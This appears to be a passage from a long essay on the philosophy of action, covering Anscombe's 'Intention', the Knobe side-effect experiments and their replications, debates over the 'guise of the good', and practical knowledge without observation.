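Now suppose that the poisoner hires a man specially to pump poisoned water into the house. The hired man is just as indifferent to the inhabitants and wants only the money. He may tell himself that he intends only to earn a living and that the poisoning is unintentional. Anscombe dismisses as "bosh" the idea that someone could settle what he intends by making such a little speech to himself. If we ask the hired man why he is pumping poisoned water, he can answer that he is paid to do so and would earn nothing for pumping clean water.

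Someone who chooses something as a means has a reason for doing it, so she cannot reject the question of why she is doing it, even if she dislikes it and wishes there were another way, as a patient dislikes having a tooth out. This helps with the puzzle that Nowell-Smith raised about Truman, who signed an order, had two cities bombed, killed their inhabitants and hoped to bring about a surrender that would save lives. If he killed the inhabitants in order to bring about the surrender, then the killing belongs in the series of descriptions that runs from the signature to the surrender. His defenders can add that he was also trying to save lives, but that further aim does not remove the killing from the series.

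They might reply that Truman did not strictly need anyone to die. He needed the Japanese government to see that it could not go on fighting, and the surrender would have served him just as well if the inhabitants had somehow survived. The hired man could likewise say that he needed only to get the water into the cistern, and it made no difference to him whether anyone drank it. Most people will find these replies absurd, and Anscombe's impatience with little speeches suggests that she would too. But the order of descriptions doesn't explain why they are absurd. To answer them, we need to know when an effect is so close to the chosen means that nobody can intend one without the other, and philosophers still disagree about that.

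Anscombe denies that the regular pumper poisons the household intentionally, but she doesn't think this clears him of guilt, because guilt doesn't depend only on what someone intended. In *Mr Truman's Degree*, she had written that people who attack munitions factories as carefully as they can are not murderers, even if they are certain to kill some innocent people. But she added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder." The regular pumper has not considered the possibilities at all. He lets a household die, families included, to avoid missing a day's work.

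### Can a side effect be intentional?

A side effect, in this debate, is something that an agent foresees but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. In 1976, Gilbert Harman described a sniper who shoots at an enemy soldier knowing that the noise will alert the other soldiers to his presence. The sniper has decided that the shot is worth the risk. Harman says that the sniper alerts them intentionally but does not intend to alert them.

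Michael Bratman reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s by asking what intentions are for. When someone intends to do something, she works out how to do it, avoids plans that would conflict with it, and tries again if her first attempt fails. A runner may know that a marathon will wear down a pair of shoes he is fond of. He doesn't intend to wear them down, since he makes no plans to do so and won't scuff them on the pavement if they come through the race undamaged. But Bratman thinks he may still wear them down intentionally if he considered the damage beforehand and ran anyway.

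Harman and Bratman therefore reject a principle Anscombe relies on, that whoever does something intentionally also intends to do it. Anscombe could answer that the sniper's reason for firing in spite of the noise is not a reason for alerting the enemy. Asked why he was alerting them, he would say that he couldn't help it if he was going to shoot, which is much like the regular pumper's answer. Harman can accept all of this and still insist that "intentionally" is the right word for what the sniper does, since he did it knowingly and after weighing it up. The two sides then agree about the sniper's state of mind but disagree about how to apply the word, so it seems reasonable to find out how people ordinarily apply it.

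### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, explored this question by giving 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one version the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help it. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed (or helped).

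Each person read one version, chosen at random. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends his soldiers up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When this moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said that he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said that he took them out of it intentionally. People also blamed the chairman and the lieutenant for the harm, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, but gave them little praise for the benefit, averaging 1.4.

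The result has held up unusually well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 well-known psychological experiments with large samples in many places. About half failed to replicate, but the chairman experiment succeeded, with a larger effect than Knobe had found. Nearly 8,000 people rated how intentionally the chairman had acted on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the benefit. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) put the two stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, of whom 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% the benefit. The gap was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points wider among people in managerial jobs.

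At least one attempt to replicate the effect failed. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 416 Iranian students sixteen stories, half about harm and half about help, and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. Only 26 students read each story, so the study could have missed all but fairly large differences, and it doesn't cast much doubt on the original result. But it suggests the effect may depend on the story or the reader.

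The chairman's remark is very close to that of the regular pumper, who didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, the chairman does not harm the environment intentionally, but about nine in ten Germans say he does. This disagreement matters most if Wiseman is right that *Intention* describes how people use a concept they already have, since a company damaging the environment for profit is an ordinary case for applying that concept.

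People do side with Anscombe when asked about the chairman's intention. In Knobe's *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, 87% of those who read the harm story and were asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally said that he did. But when Knobe asked others whether it was the chairman's intention to harm it, only 29% said yes. So most people recognise the distinction that Anscombe needed for Truman, between the harm that someone aims at and the harm that he merely accepts, but they don't use the word "intentionally" to mark it. This is also awkward for Anscombe because she argued that "intentionally" and "with the intention of" express a single concept, and people use them differently in this ordinary case.

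Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional only because "He didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. To test this, Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to increase profits". This is also a good test of Anscombe's account, in which "in order to" links each description of an action to the next. On a scale from −3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"), the sentence about harm averaged +0.6 and the matching sentence about help averaged −1. The difference is real, and reluctance to excuse the chairman does not easily explain it. But +0.6 is close to the midpoint, so people were hardly confident that he harmed the environment for the sake of profit.

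Anscombe could also object that Knobe made people choose between yes and no. In §49 she says that the known results of an intentional action can be voluntary without being intentional, if the agent could have prevented them by giving up the action. On this view the chairman harmed the environment voluntarily, and people may have said "intentionally" because it was the closest answer available. This would explain the answers about harm but not those about help, since the chairman could have prevented the benefit just as easily, and hardly anyone said that he brought it about intentionally.

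So the badness of the effect must somehow influence people's answers. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. If disapproval is simply biasing people's answers, Anscombe can keep her account. But if the concept is sensitive to whether an effect is good or bad, her account is incomplete, because a man who says "I didn't care about that" refuses the question "Why?" in the same way whether he has poisoned a household or cured it.

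## What makes an answer to "Why?" a reason for acting?

A man hears a military band and starts pacing up and down. If we ask him why, he says the music excites him. Like the woman who falls because she is dizzy, he has given a mental cause, not a reason for acting. Anscombe discusses the difference in §§9–15.

In §11, Anscombe explains a mental cause as what someone would describe if asked what they saw, heard or felt, or what came into their mind, that led to this. The cause need not be mental; it can be a noise, for example. It can produce feelings and thoughts as well as actions. In §10, she describes a child who saw a scrap of red material on the stairs and asked his nurse what it was. The nurse presumably said "a bit of satin", but he heard "a bit of Satan" and was terrified. He was afraid of the scrap, but the nurse's remark caused his fear. Saying what produced a fear is therefore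 different from saying what one is afraid of, just as saying what produced an action is different from giving one's reason for it.

Anscombe thinks that mental causes matter very little in themselves. She discusses them because people naturally think that a motive is whatever moves someone to act, which would make every motive a mental cause. She agrees that if I go to the cupboard to get an apple, I can sometimes say that a desire for apples made me go, because people do sometimes feel such desires. But someone who hears a knock may go downstairs to open the door without feeling any desire to open it. Philosophers who believe that reasons are causes reply that a desire need not be felt, which is a separate dispute.

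### Revenge, friendship and the future

Anscombe calls a motive forward-looking if it is a further intention, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch her camera. An answer of this kind can't state a mental cause, since something that hasn't happened yet can't have produced what she is doing. But not every mention of the future gives an intelligible aim. In §22, Anscombe supposes that we tell the woman her camera is in the cellar. The woman agrees, and agrees that going upstairs won't help her get it, but says she is still going upstairs to get it. We no longer understand her, because her answer makes sense only if she sees going upstairs as an early stage of something that could end with the camera in her hands.

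Revenge is harder to separate from a mental cause, because the avenger's answer, "He killed my brother," refers to an earlier event, just as "The noise made me jump" does. The killing is itself the revenge, so revenge is not a further aim that the killing achieves. In §14 Anscombe argues that revenge differs from a mental cause because the avenger sees both the earlier event and his own response as harm. Gratitude, remorse and pity also involve good or harm. Nobody can show gratitude by trying to injure the person who helped him, or express remorse by arranging treats for himself.

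This gives Anscombe a way to test whether an answer states a reason. Suppose a woman plans to let down her neighbour's tyres because he has poisoned her apple tree, and someone shows her that what he poured on it was fertiliser. She will either give up the plan or find a different reason for it. If she has already let the tyres down, she can no longer say "Because he poisoned my tree", only "Because I thought he had." Anscombe says the same would happen if the revenge itself turned out to be harmless. The man pacing to the band has nothing to withdraw, because even if we convince him that the music is harmless or good for him, it will still be what set him pacing.

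The man who jumped back from the crocodile said that its leap and bark made him jump, and this is still true if he learns that the crocodile was mechanical. Fear might seem to be a difficult case here because he may then say "I thought it was real", much as the woman does about her tree. But what he has learned about the cause doesn't require him to stop calling it the cause.

Anscombe's third group consists of interpretative motives, such as friendship, curiosity and spite. Suppose a man carries a colleague's furniture upstairs and says he did it out of friendship. He isn't repaying a favour, and he need not want anything beyond getting the furniture there. Anscombe says in §13 that someone who gives such a motive asks us to see the action in a certain light, though it can be very difficult to tell whether the light is a true one. The groups also overlap. Someone who acts "for fear of" an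 accident may simply be acting to prevent one, and the motive is then forward-looking.

One of Anscombe's borderline cases in §15 is a guest who hangs his hat on a peg because his host told him to. If we must decide whether the host's words were a reason or a cause, we can try arguing with the guest. We can sensibly ask him, "But why do what he says?", and he might reply that his host has done a lot for him. We can't argue this way with somebody who jumps at a noise, and can only suggest that he see a doctor about his nerves. The host's words count as a reason because the guest can connect them with something he thinks good or bad. Anscombe returns to such connections when she discusses practical reasoning.

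### How a farmer reasons

Practical reasoning is reasoning from something wanted to an action that serves it. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small 2022) quotes Anscombe's complaint that philosophers usually treat it as ordinary reasoning with a conclusion such as "I ought to do such-and-such". For Anscombe, as for Aristotle, practical reasoning leads to an action. She argues in §33 that proving in the ordinary way that someone must do a particular thing might require a premise like "Do everything conducive to not having a car crash", which nobody could obey. A driver can avoid a crash by abandoning her car in the gateway on her left or in the one on her right, but she can't do both.

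In §35 Anscombe mentions a man who reasons that there are Jersey cows in Hereford market, so he'll go there. If he is a farmer, we might fill out his reasoning like this:

1. A farm like mine could do with a cow that gives rich milk.
2. Jerseys give rich milk.
3. There are Jerseys for sale in Hereford market.
4. The van will get me to Hereford.

When the farmer gets into the van to go to Hereford market, "I want a Jersey" is not among his premises, and Anscombe thinks it would be a mistake to add it. He is reasoning about cows and markets, not about his own state of mind. But if he didn't want the cow, his reasoning would not lead him to get into the van. His neighbour, who is giving up farming, could accept the same premises about his own farm and still stay at home. We can infer from the farmer's reasoning what he probably wants, though Anscombe notes that a man who reasons this way and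 goes to the market may be planning to steal a cow.

If we ask the farmer why he is getting into the van, he will say that he is driving to Hereford. If we ask why he is doing that, he will say that he is going to buy a Jersey, and if we ask why again, that his farm could do with the milk. His answers go from the last premise back to the first. Michael Thompson, in his encyclopedia entry on Anscombe, points out that asking "Why?" reverses the order in which an agent reasons from end to means. The same is true of the man at the pump.

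The farmer need not have thought any of this when he got into the van, and may have been thinking about lunch. Anscombe says in §42 that Aristotle's account would generally be absurd as a description of mental processes, and that it is interesting because it describes an order that is there whenever people act with further intentions. She admits that her own series of questions is just as artificial, since people seldom ask "Why?" again and again. But we can often see the order in what someone does. For example, the farmer would get out of the van if he heard that the market was closed, and would borrow his brother's if the van wouldn't start.

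### A saucer of mud

The farmer's answers stop at what his farm could do with. In §37 Anscombe argues against the view that such answers could stop anywhere because people can want anything they might be able to get. She invites anyone who believes this to tell somebody, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for. If the speaker replies that he doesn't want it for anything, the other person may try to find out what he sees in it, such as whether the mud is a symbol of something, whether he finds it delightful, or whether he simply wants something to call his own. Any of these would begin to make sense of him. But if he answers that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, so he need not say what is desirable about mud, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

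Anscombe also imagines someone who says "I want a pin" and denies wanting it for anything. We give him one, he thanks us and says his want is gratified, and then he puts the pin down and forgets it. We have little reason to say that he wanted a pin. He might as well have wanted to see whether we would take the trouble to give him one. Anscombe had said in §36 that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, which animals do too. The man did try to get the pin, in a way, but nothing he does with it shows what he wanted it for or what he liked about it.

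Both men fail to give a desirability characterisation. This is a description of the thing wanted that shows what the agent sees as good about it, for example that it is pleasant, healthy, or suitable for a farm like his. Once we have understood such an answer, we need not keep asking "What for?", though we can separately ask whether the thing really is healthy or whether he ought to spend his money on it.

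An answer can stop the "Why?" questions without showing that the action is morally good. In §38, Anscombe imagines some Nazis who are trapped and certain to die, with a compound full of Jewish children nearby. One of them starts setting up a mortar. Asked why, he says that it is the best way of killing the children. Asked why he wants to kill them, he says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anscombe counts this as a desirability characterisation, since he has said what he finds desirable in a monstrous act.

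The agent can also be wrong about the facts. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes two of Anscombe's requirements, that a man see what he wants "under the aspect of some good" and that this be one of the many real forms of good. Someone who buys a worthless tonic for his health meets both, because health is a real form of good even though the tonic won't improve his. In §40, Anscombe compares good as the object of wanting to truth as the object of judgment. People can still make false judgments and want things that are bad for them.

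### Actions out of emotion

The "guise of the good" is the idea that people act for what they see as good. Versions of it go back to Plato and Aristotle, but in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin (2023) describes a modern backlash led by Michael Stocker, Velleman, Rosalind Hursthouse and Setiya. According to Kirwin, their basic complaint is that the idea makes human action look neater than it often is.

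In 1991, Hursthouse drew attention to what she called "arational" actions, which people do in the grip of an emotion, such as jumping for joy, shouting at objects in anger or tearing their clothes in grief. Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* quotes her three conditions: the action is intentional, the agent doesn't do it for a reason, and she wouldn't have done it without the emotion. In Hursthouse's best-known example, Jane gouges out the eyes in a photograph of Joan in a wave of hatred for her. Jane doesn't think this will hurt Joan.

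Hursthouse used these examples against the view, associated with Davidson, that we explain an intentional action by citing something the agent wanted and her belief that the action would serve it. Michael Smith and Peter Goldie defended the view against her. The simplest defence is that Jane wanted to gouge out the eyes in the photograph and believed that she was doing so. Andrea Scarantino and Michael Nielsen argue in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* that this defence fails, because such pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. Even if the simple defence is right about what caused Jane to act, it doesn't explain what she saw in gouging out the eyes, which is what Anscombe would want to know.

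Anscombe accepts that people doodle for no reason, but what Jane did is at least as odd as spreading one's green books on the roof. We couldn't understand the man who did that, but we understand Jane as soon as we hear that she hates Joan. Her hatred seems to make sense of her action, even if she saw nothing good in it.

Anscombe could accept the example but reject Hursthouse's claim that Jane acts for no reason, replying that hatred is an interpretative motive and so "Because I hate her" does give a reason for acting. This seems right, but it creates a problem, because Jane now acts for a reason without seeing any good in what she does. A defender of the guise of the good might say that Jane thinks the gouging is a fitting response to someone like Joan. People do think of wearing black to a funeral as fitting, but it is much less plausible that someone who kicks a door thinks of the kick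 that way. Anscombe's arguments about mud and pins concern things that people want and try to get, and they do not show that people who act out of an emotion must also see some good in what they do.

### Satan and the broken crockery

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. His main argument compares desire with belief. We regard something as true even when we assume it for the sake of argument or fantasise about it, but believing it also involves trying to get the truth right. This is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am." If desire aimed at the good in the same way, nobody could want something under the description of being worthless or harmful, but Velleman thinks that people in silly, self-destructive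 or despairing moods do. On his view, desire aims only at what seems attainable, so I can wish that I had lived in ancient Rome but can't desire it.

He also objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. This is a problem for anyone who identifies desires with judgments of value, as Davidson came close to doing when he suggested that a cook who wants to improve a stew would naturally express his desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." Anscombe's view is less demanding. A child who says she wants a biscuit because it is sweet has told us what is good about it, even if she couldn't follow a discussion of value.

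Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, defends the idea similarly. An agent must believe that his action has a feature that is in fact good-making, but he need not think of it as such. Raz describes a miner who votes to keep his colliery open with no hope of saving it. "No hope. Just principles", he says. He may deny that his vote does any good, meaning that it won't bring anything about. But he thinks that his principles require it, which is enough to give it value in Raz's broad sense.

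Velleman's other counterexample is Satan, who says "Evil be thou my Good" in *Paradise Lost*. Anscombe discusses the same line in §39. She thinks it need not be senseless, because if we ask Satan what is good about evil, he might reply that good is slavish and inglorious and that he keeps his liberty by choosing evil. Velleman objects that a Satan who loves liberty and glory is "a rather sappy Satan". Milton's poem supports Anscombe, since its Satan says that it is better to reign in Hell than to serve in Heaven. He also doesn't seem sappy, since he is willing to ruin the human race to keep his pride intact.

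Despair is a harder case. Velleman imagines that a terrible disappointment has made every attempt to improve things seem absurd to him. He stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He does it because it is utterly worthless, not to feel better, since trying to feel better seems as ridiculous as anything else. If it seemed good for someone in despair, he would refuse. Velleman insists that he still has a reason, because doing something bad makes sense in the light of his mood. The philosopher Alex Gregory notes that Velleman seems to keep something like the "guise of reasons", the idea that we desire to do only what we believe we have reason to do.

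If we ask this man what is good about smashing plates, he can't give an answer like Satan's, because any answer would put him off. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, sets Kierkegaard and Anscombe against Velleman. Kierkegaard described people who defiantly cling to their misery as evidence against existence, and so see a point in staying miserable. Velleman could reply that he was describing someone else, who doesn't want to prove anything. It's hard to be sure that anyone has ever been in quite that state, but it doesn't seem impossible, and Anscombe's discussion of Satan gives her no reply to it. She could treat despair, like hatred, as an interpretative motive, but she would again have to allow that a person can act for a reason without seeing any good in what he does.

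Raz accepts that there are exceptions, as when people idly touch a spot on the wall or kick things in anger, or when a kleptomaniac may steal a tin of gherkins that she sees no reason to take. He therefore restricts the claim to actions done with an intention that the agent could also have had when she wasn't acting on it, as she might intend today to fly to New York next week. He thinks the kleptomaniac doesn't refute even the unrestricted claim, because her normal powers of agency are impaired. The man with the crockery is harder to dismiss on that ground, since he controls what he does and can explain it at length.

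### Acting for a reason without seeing any good

Setiya rejects the guise of the good altogether. *Practical Knowledge*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports his argument that the reasons that explain an action are distinct from those that justify it, so an agent can act for a reason without thinking there is anything to be said for what she does. In his survey of work on intention since Anscombe, Setiya presents an alternative based on self-knowledge, in which someone who acts for a reason knows an explanation of her action that cites that reason.

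Anscombe's pacing man seems to be a counterexample to Setiya's account, since he knows that the music explains his pacing, but it is not his reason for pacing. Setiya can answer that when someone acts for a reason, her belief about why she is acting is part of her intention and helps to guide what she does. The pacing man's belief about the music need not guide his pacing. If this answer works, Setiya can separate reasons from mental causes without mentioning good or harm, which Anscombe used to separate them in the case of revenge.

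Setiya's survey also raises the problem of weakness of will, as when a smoker concludes that she ought to quit but decides to keep smoking. Such cases are hard to reconcile with Davidson's later view that to intend something is to judge, without qualification, that it is desirable. But Anscombe requires only that the smoker see something good about smoking, and the smoker can say that it is pleasant.

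In *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, Boswell (2018) discusses another of Setiya's objections, that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible. Boswell supports this with the true story of a man called Dave, who was walking home one night when it struck him that he should kneel in the road in front of an approaching car. The car stopped in time, and when the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave said he didn't know. Twenty-five years later he still couldn't explain it. Kneeling had seemed to him the thing to do, but he could not say what was good about it. Boswell replies that an action makes sense to an agent only if she sees some specific form of good in it. Anscombe asks for something close to this from the man who wants the mud, because his "I want it", like Dave's "I should", leaves us asking "What for?"

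Boswell also mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio within reach, though not in order to hear anything. Suppose we ask him why and he says "Because it was off." He knows what he is doing, and we can suppose that he is right about what prompts him and that this belief guides his hand. It is hard to see why Setiya should deny that the man has given his reason. Anscombe would ask him what is good about having the radio on. Until he answered, she would have no more reason to say that he wanted it on than to say that the other man wanted a pin.

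## How can people know what they are doing without observing it?

The man who turns on radios can't say what is good about having them on, but he knows that he is turning them on, and he doesn't find this out by watching his hand. Anscombe thinks that people know all their intentional actions without observation. Her standard example of knowledge without observation, from §8, is a man's knowledge of the position of his own limbs. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces this case to Wittgenstein and describes how Anscombe extended the idea to what people intend.

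### Knees and walls

Someone who observes a thing can usually describe her evidence separately from the thing itself. A woman who thinks she hears a burglar downstairs can still say that she heard a creak, even if she is wrong about the burglar. A man who says that his leg is bent has no such separate evidence to describe. Anscombe allows in §28 that he might not know it without sensations in the leg, but he doesn't infer it from them.

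Anscombe still counts this as knowledge because a person can get it wrong. After a spinal injection, a patient may say that his leg is bent when it is straight. We understand what he says, but it is false. She contrasts him with a man who says that his foot is sore, but who nurses his hand and doesn't mind how roughly we treat the foot. We wouldn't say he was mistaken about where he felt pain, because we wouldn't know what he meant.

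In §28 Anscombe turns from the example of legs to that of someone painting a wall yellow. The wall is not part of his body, and anyone in the room can see what colour it is turning. If the tin contains white paint, he is painting the wall white, whatever he believes. So it seems that he has to look to know what he is doing. She develops this difficulty in §29 with the example of opening a window. To open a window is to make certain movements with a certain result, so to know that one is opening it must be to know that this is taking place. An onlooker can know the same thing, under the same description, by watching.

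Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, explains why this is puzzling even though people often know the same thing in different ways. I may know that it rained last night because I saw it or because you told me. But if you told me, my knowledge still depends on somebody having observed the rain, whereas the painter's knowledge, if Anscombe is right, does not depend on anybody's observation. And it is hard to see what besides perception could connect him with the wall he is painting.

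### Retreating into the mind

In §§29–30, Anscombe rejects several versions of the view that the painter knows without observation only something like his intention or the movement of his arm, and learns the rest by looking at the wall.

On one version, the agent performs an act of will, which he knows directly, and then observes its results. Anscombe calls this "a mad account". The only separate act of willing she can make sense of is staring at something and willing it to move. People say that this works on an arm but not on a matchbox. She answers that if she wills her arm to move in that way, it won't, and that if they mean only that she can move her arm, she can move a matchbox too. A philosopher who believes in acts of will and considers this a parody would have to say what such an act is, if it is neither staring and willing nor simply moving the arm.

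Anscombe rejects the view that, in the sense that matters, I do whatever I think I am doing. On this view, if I think I am moving my toe and it stays still, I have still done my part, and it is only luck when the toe moves as well. She finds the same thought in Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus*, which says that if everything we wished for happened, this would be a "grace of fate". She replies that if it is luck that the window opens, it is also luck that my toe moves, which leaves only my intention. But putting my intention into words is also something I do intentionally, so that depends on luck too.

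People often know what they are achieving by their movements better than they know the movements themselves, so limiting knowledge without observation to bodily movements doesn't make it more secure. A woman pushing a boat out from the shore knows that she is doing so, though she would have trouble saying how she is shifting her weight. If she has to keep a mechanism level by hand, she knows that she is keeping it level, but she probably couldn't repeat the movements without it. Anscombe uses examples like these in §30 to argue that the only description an agent clearly knows of what she is doing may be of something at a distance from her.

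Anscombe can accept the objection that the woman does know her movements, even if she can't put them into words. Anscombe needs only the weaker claim that the woman doesn't use a description of her movements to work out that she is pushing the boat. That seems right, since the woman has no such description.

Anscombe's formula was "I do what happens". When what I would say I am doing is also a description of what is happening, there is no distinction between my doing it and its happening. She admits in §29 that everyone who heard the formula found it extremely paradoxical. They assumed that people can know what happens only by observing it, and she had argued that people know what they are doing without observing it. Özaltun treats the formula and the claim about knowledge as two aspects of one idea. Suppose I am opening a window. If the window's opening were not part of what I am doing,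 I would have to watch like a bystander to find out whether it had opened.

### What the eyes are for

Someone who writes a sentence with her eyes shut can say what she is writing without observing it, and the words she mentions will almost always appear on the paper. Looking would still help, because otherwise she may not notice that the pen has run dry or that she has written over the edge of the paper onto the table. Anscombe suggests in §29 that observation generally helps us in this way to do things properly, but isn't how we know what we are doing.

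The agent also learns much beforehand through observation. The painter has read the label on the tin and learned from experience that paint covers walls. In §28 Anscombe says that such background opinions can come from anywhere, including hearsay and superstition. If the painter's opinion about the tin is correct, he can intend to paint the wall yellow by brushing it with the paint inside. When he does so, he knows without observation that he is painting it yellow.

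Anscombe's account of practical reasoning suggests that a painter doesn't have to infer that he is painting a wall yellow, though he may seem to conclude this from knowing that he is brushing paint onto the wall and that the paint is yellow. He wanted a yellow wall, saw that this paint was yellow, and so picked up this tin. He used the fact about the paint to decide what to do, as the farmer used the fact about Jerseys in Hereford, and he doesn't have to use it again to find out what he is doing. An onlooker who had read the label but couldn't see the wall would have to infer that he was painting it yellow.

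### The shopping list

Anscombe begins her own solution in §31 by asking what would contradict a man who tells us what he is doing. She retells a magazine story about a soldier whose doctor ordered him to clench his teeth. The soldier took out his false teeth, handed them to the doctor and told the doctor to clench them. He can't carry out the order because his teeth are false, but that fact doesn't contradict the order. Only a counter-order, "Don't clench your teeth", would contradict it. Similarly, if the man at the pump says he is replenishing the water supply, a hole in the pipe defeats his statement. But Anscombe thinks that someone really contradicts him by saying "Oh no, you aren't" and starting to break the pipe with a pickaxe.

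Anscombe sees that the comparison with an order has a limit, because the man at the pump is supposed to know something and an order is not knowledge. In §32 she therefore considers a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, and he should correct it. It would be absurd for the shopper to fix his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his own list. His mistake is in what he bought, so he has to go back to the shop.

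A shopper who comes home without something on his list has not necessarily made a mistake in what he did. He may have changed his mind, or the list may have been foolish. Anscombe says nobody would blame her shopping if she went out in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on her list and came back without any. The mistake is in what the shopper does only when nothing is wrong except the mismatch with the list.

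People can make the same mistake about what they are doing at the moment. Anscombe imagines saying to herself "Now I press Button A" while she presses Button B. What she says is untrue, but we would tell her that she had pressed the wrong button, not that she should describe her actions more carefully. In §2, she uses a phrase from the ancient Greek philosopher Theophrastus to describe this kind of mistake as one of performance and not of judgment. A recruit who is doing his best to obey can also make it, by turning right at "Left turn!"

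The patient who wrongly says that his leg is bent should take back what he said, and it would be odd to expect him to bend the leg instead. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, extending the idea of knowledge without observation from limbs to intentions requires a change in how such knowledge can be corrected. The patient and the woman at the buttons both speak without observation, but only she should correct the mistake by changing what she does.

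Anscombe calls the detective's kind of knowledge speculative, because it has to match facts that are independent of it. The shopper's list illustrates practical knowledge, which sets the standard the action has to meet. She complains in §32 that modern philosophy has an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", on which knowledge always has to match facts that are already there.

People can still be wrong about what they are doing. In *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, Schwenkler points out that, according to Anscombe, the man at the broken pipe says something untrue when he says he is filling the cistern. Schwenkler agrees with the philosopher Adrian Haddock that in such cases the man's judgment is also mistaken, even though the fault lies in the performance. This seems the only sensible view, since the man can't know that he is filling the cistern if it is empty.

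Philosophers often describe the contrast between the two lists as a difference in "direction of fit", meaning that the record has to fit the world, while the world has to fit the shopping list. Frost (2012) argued in a doctoral dissertation that this idea is hopeless because it wrongly treats theoretical and practical thought as mirror images. The lists partly support this. If the shopper changes his mind about the butter, his list won't match his basket, even though nobody has made a mistake. But the detective can't excuse an error in his record by saying he changed his mind.

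### The cause of what it understands

In §48 Anscombe says that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", while speculative knowledge comes from the objects known. She took the phrase from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Schwenkler consults Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* to find out what the phrase means.

Aquinas was trying to explain how God knows the world. People usually get their knowledge of things from the things themselves, but God, as Aquinas conceives him, doesn't depend on anything outside himself. Augustine had already said that creatures exist because God knows them, rather than the reverse. Aquinas compares God to an architect. A visitor learns what a house is like by looking at it, but the architect's knowledge came before the house, and the house has to match what the architect had in mind.

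In §45 Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building entirely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving any reports. He has to settle every question in the right order, using only his imagination to keep track of what stage the work has reached, and Anscombe concedes that his imagination would have to be superhuman. "His knowledge of what is done is practical knowledge," she writes. Özaltun thinks that commentators have neglected this example, which serves as Anscombe's definition of practical knowledge. The man neither sees the work nor physically takes part in it, but he is still the agent because he settles what will be done next.

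Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition distinguish efficient causes from formal causes. An efficient cause produces something, as a kick produces the movement of a ball. A formal cause makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of some bricks makes them a wall and not a heap. Thomas Hobbes thought of action in terms of efficient causes. In *Leviathan* he described small motions inside the body, beginning in the imagination, that lead to walking, speaking and other visible movements.

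Anscombe says in §48 that without practical knowledge, what happens would not be the execution of an intention. She is claiming more than that practical knowledge is necessary for producing certain results. In §46 she compares actions to writing on a blackboard. There would be no human actions to ask about if there were no question "Why?", just as there would be no sentences to ask about if marks never had meanings.

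Schwenkler gives the example of Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg, to make a soufflé, for her daughter's breakfast. Suppose she didn't know what she was doing. Somebody making exactly the same movements could be making an omelette, or lunch. Vashti might still move her hand and crack an egg without knowing it, but she couldn't be moving her hand *in order to* crack the egg. Her knowledge joins these events as means and end, so it is a formal cause of what she does.

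But this explanation is incomplete, as Schwenkler shows with an example of Wittgenstein's that Anscombe mentions early in her book. In it, leaves blowing about in the wind say, "Now I'll go this way … now I'll go that way." Even if they thought of each movement as a means to the next and were always right about where they were going, they would not be acting, because the wind would move them the same way whatever they thought.

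Schwenkler turns to Aquinas for what is missing. Aquinas holds that knowledge can be practical in three respects. It may concern something the knower can bring about, it may concern how to bring it about, and it may aim at actually doing so. Vashti needs to know that the thing in her hand is an egg, but she cannot make it one, so this knowledge is speculative. If she tells her daughter how to make a soufflé only to explain why they are having cereal, she is thinking about how to make one without aiming to do so. Schwenkler concludes that an agent's knowledge of her own action must concern something within her power and must aim at getting it done.

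Such knowledge guides the action it is about. If the shopper notices that he has picked up margarine, he puts it back and looks for the butter. Anscombe suggests a similar test in §27 for a man who denies that he is poisoning the household intentionally. We tell him that the poison is old and won't work, and see how he reacts. If he meant to poison them, he will probably be annoyed or try to get fresher poison. But if he had merely noticed the face-shaped shadow on the rockery, he would have no reason to act when it disappeared.

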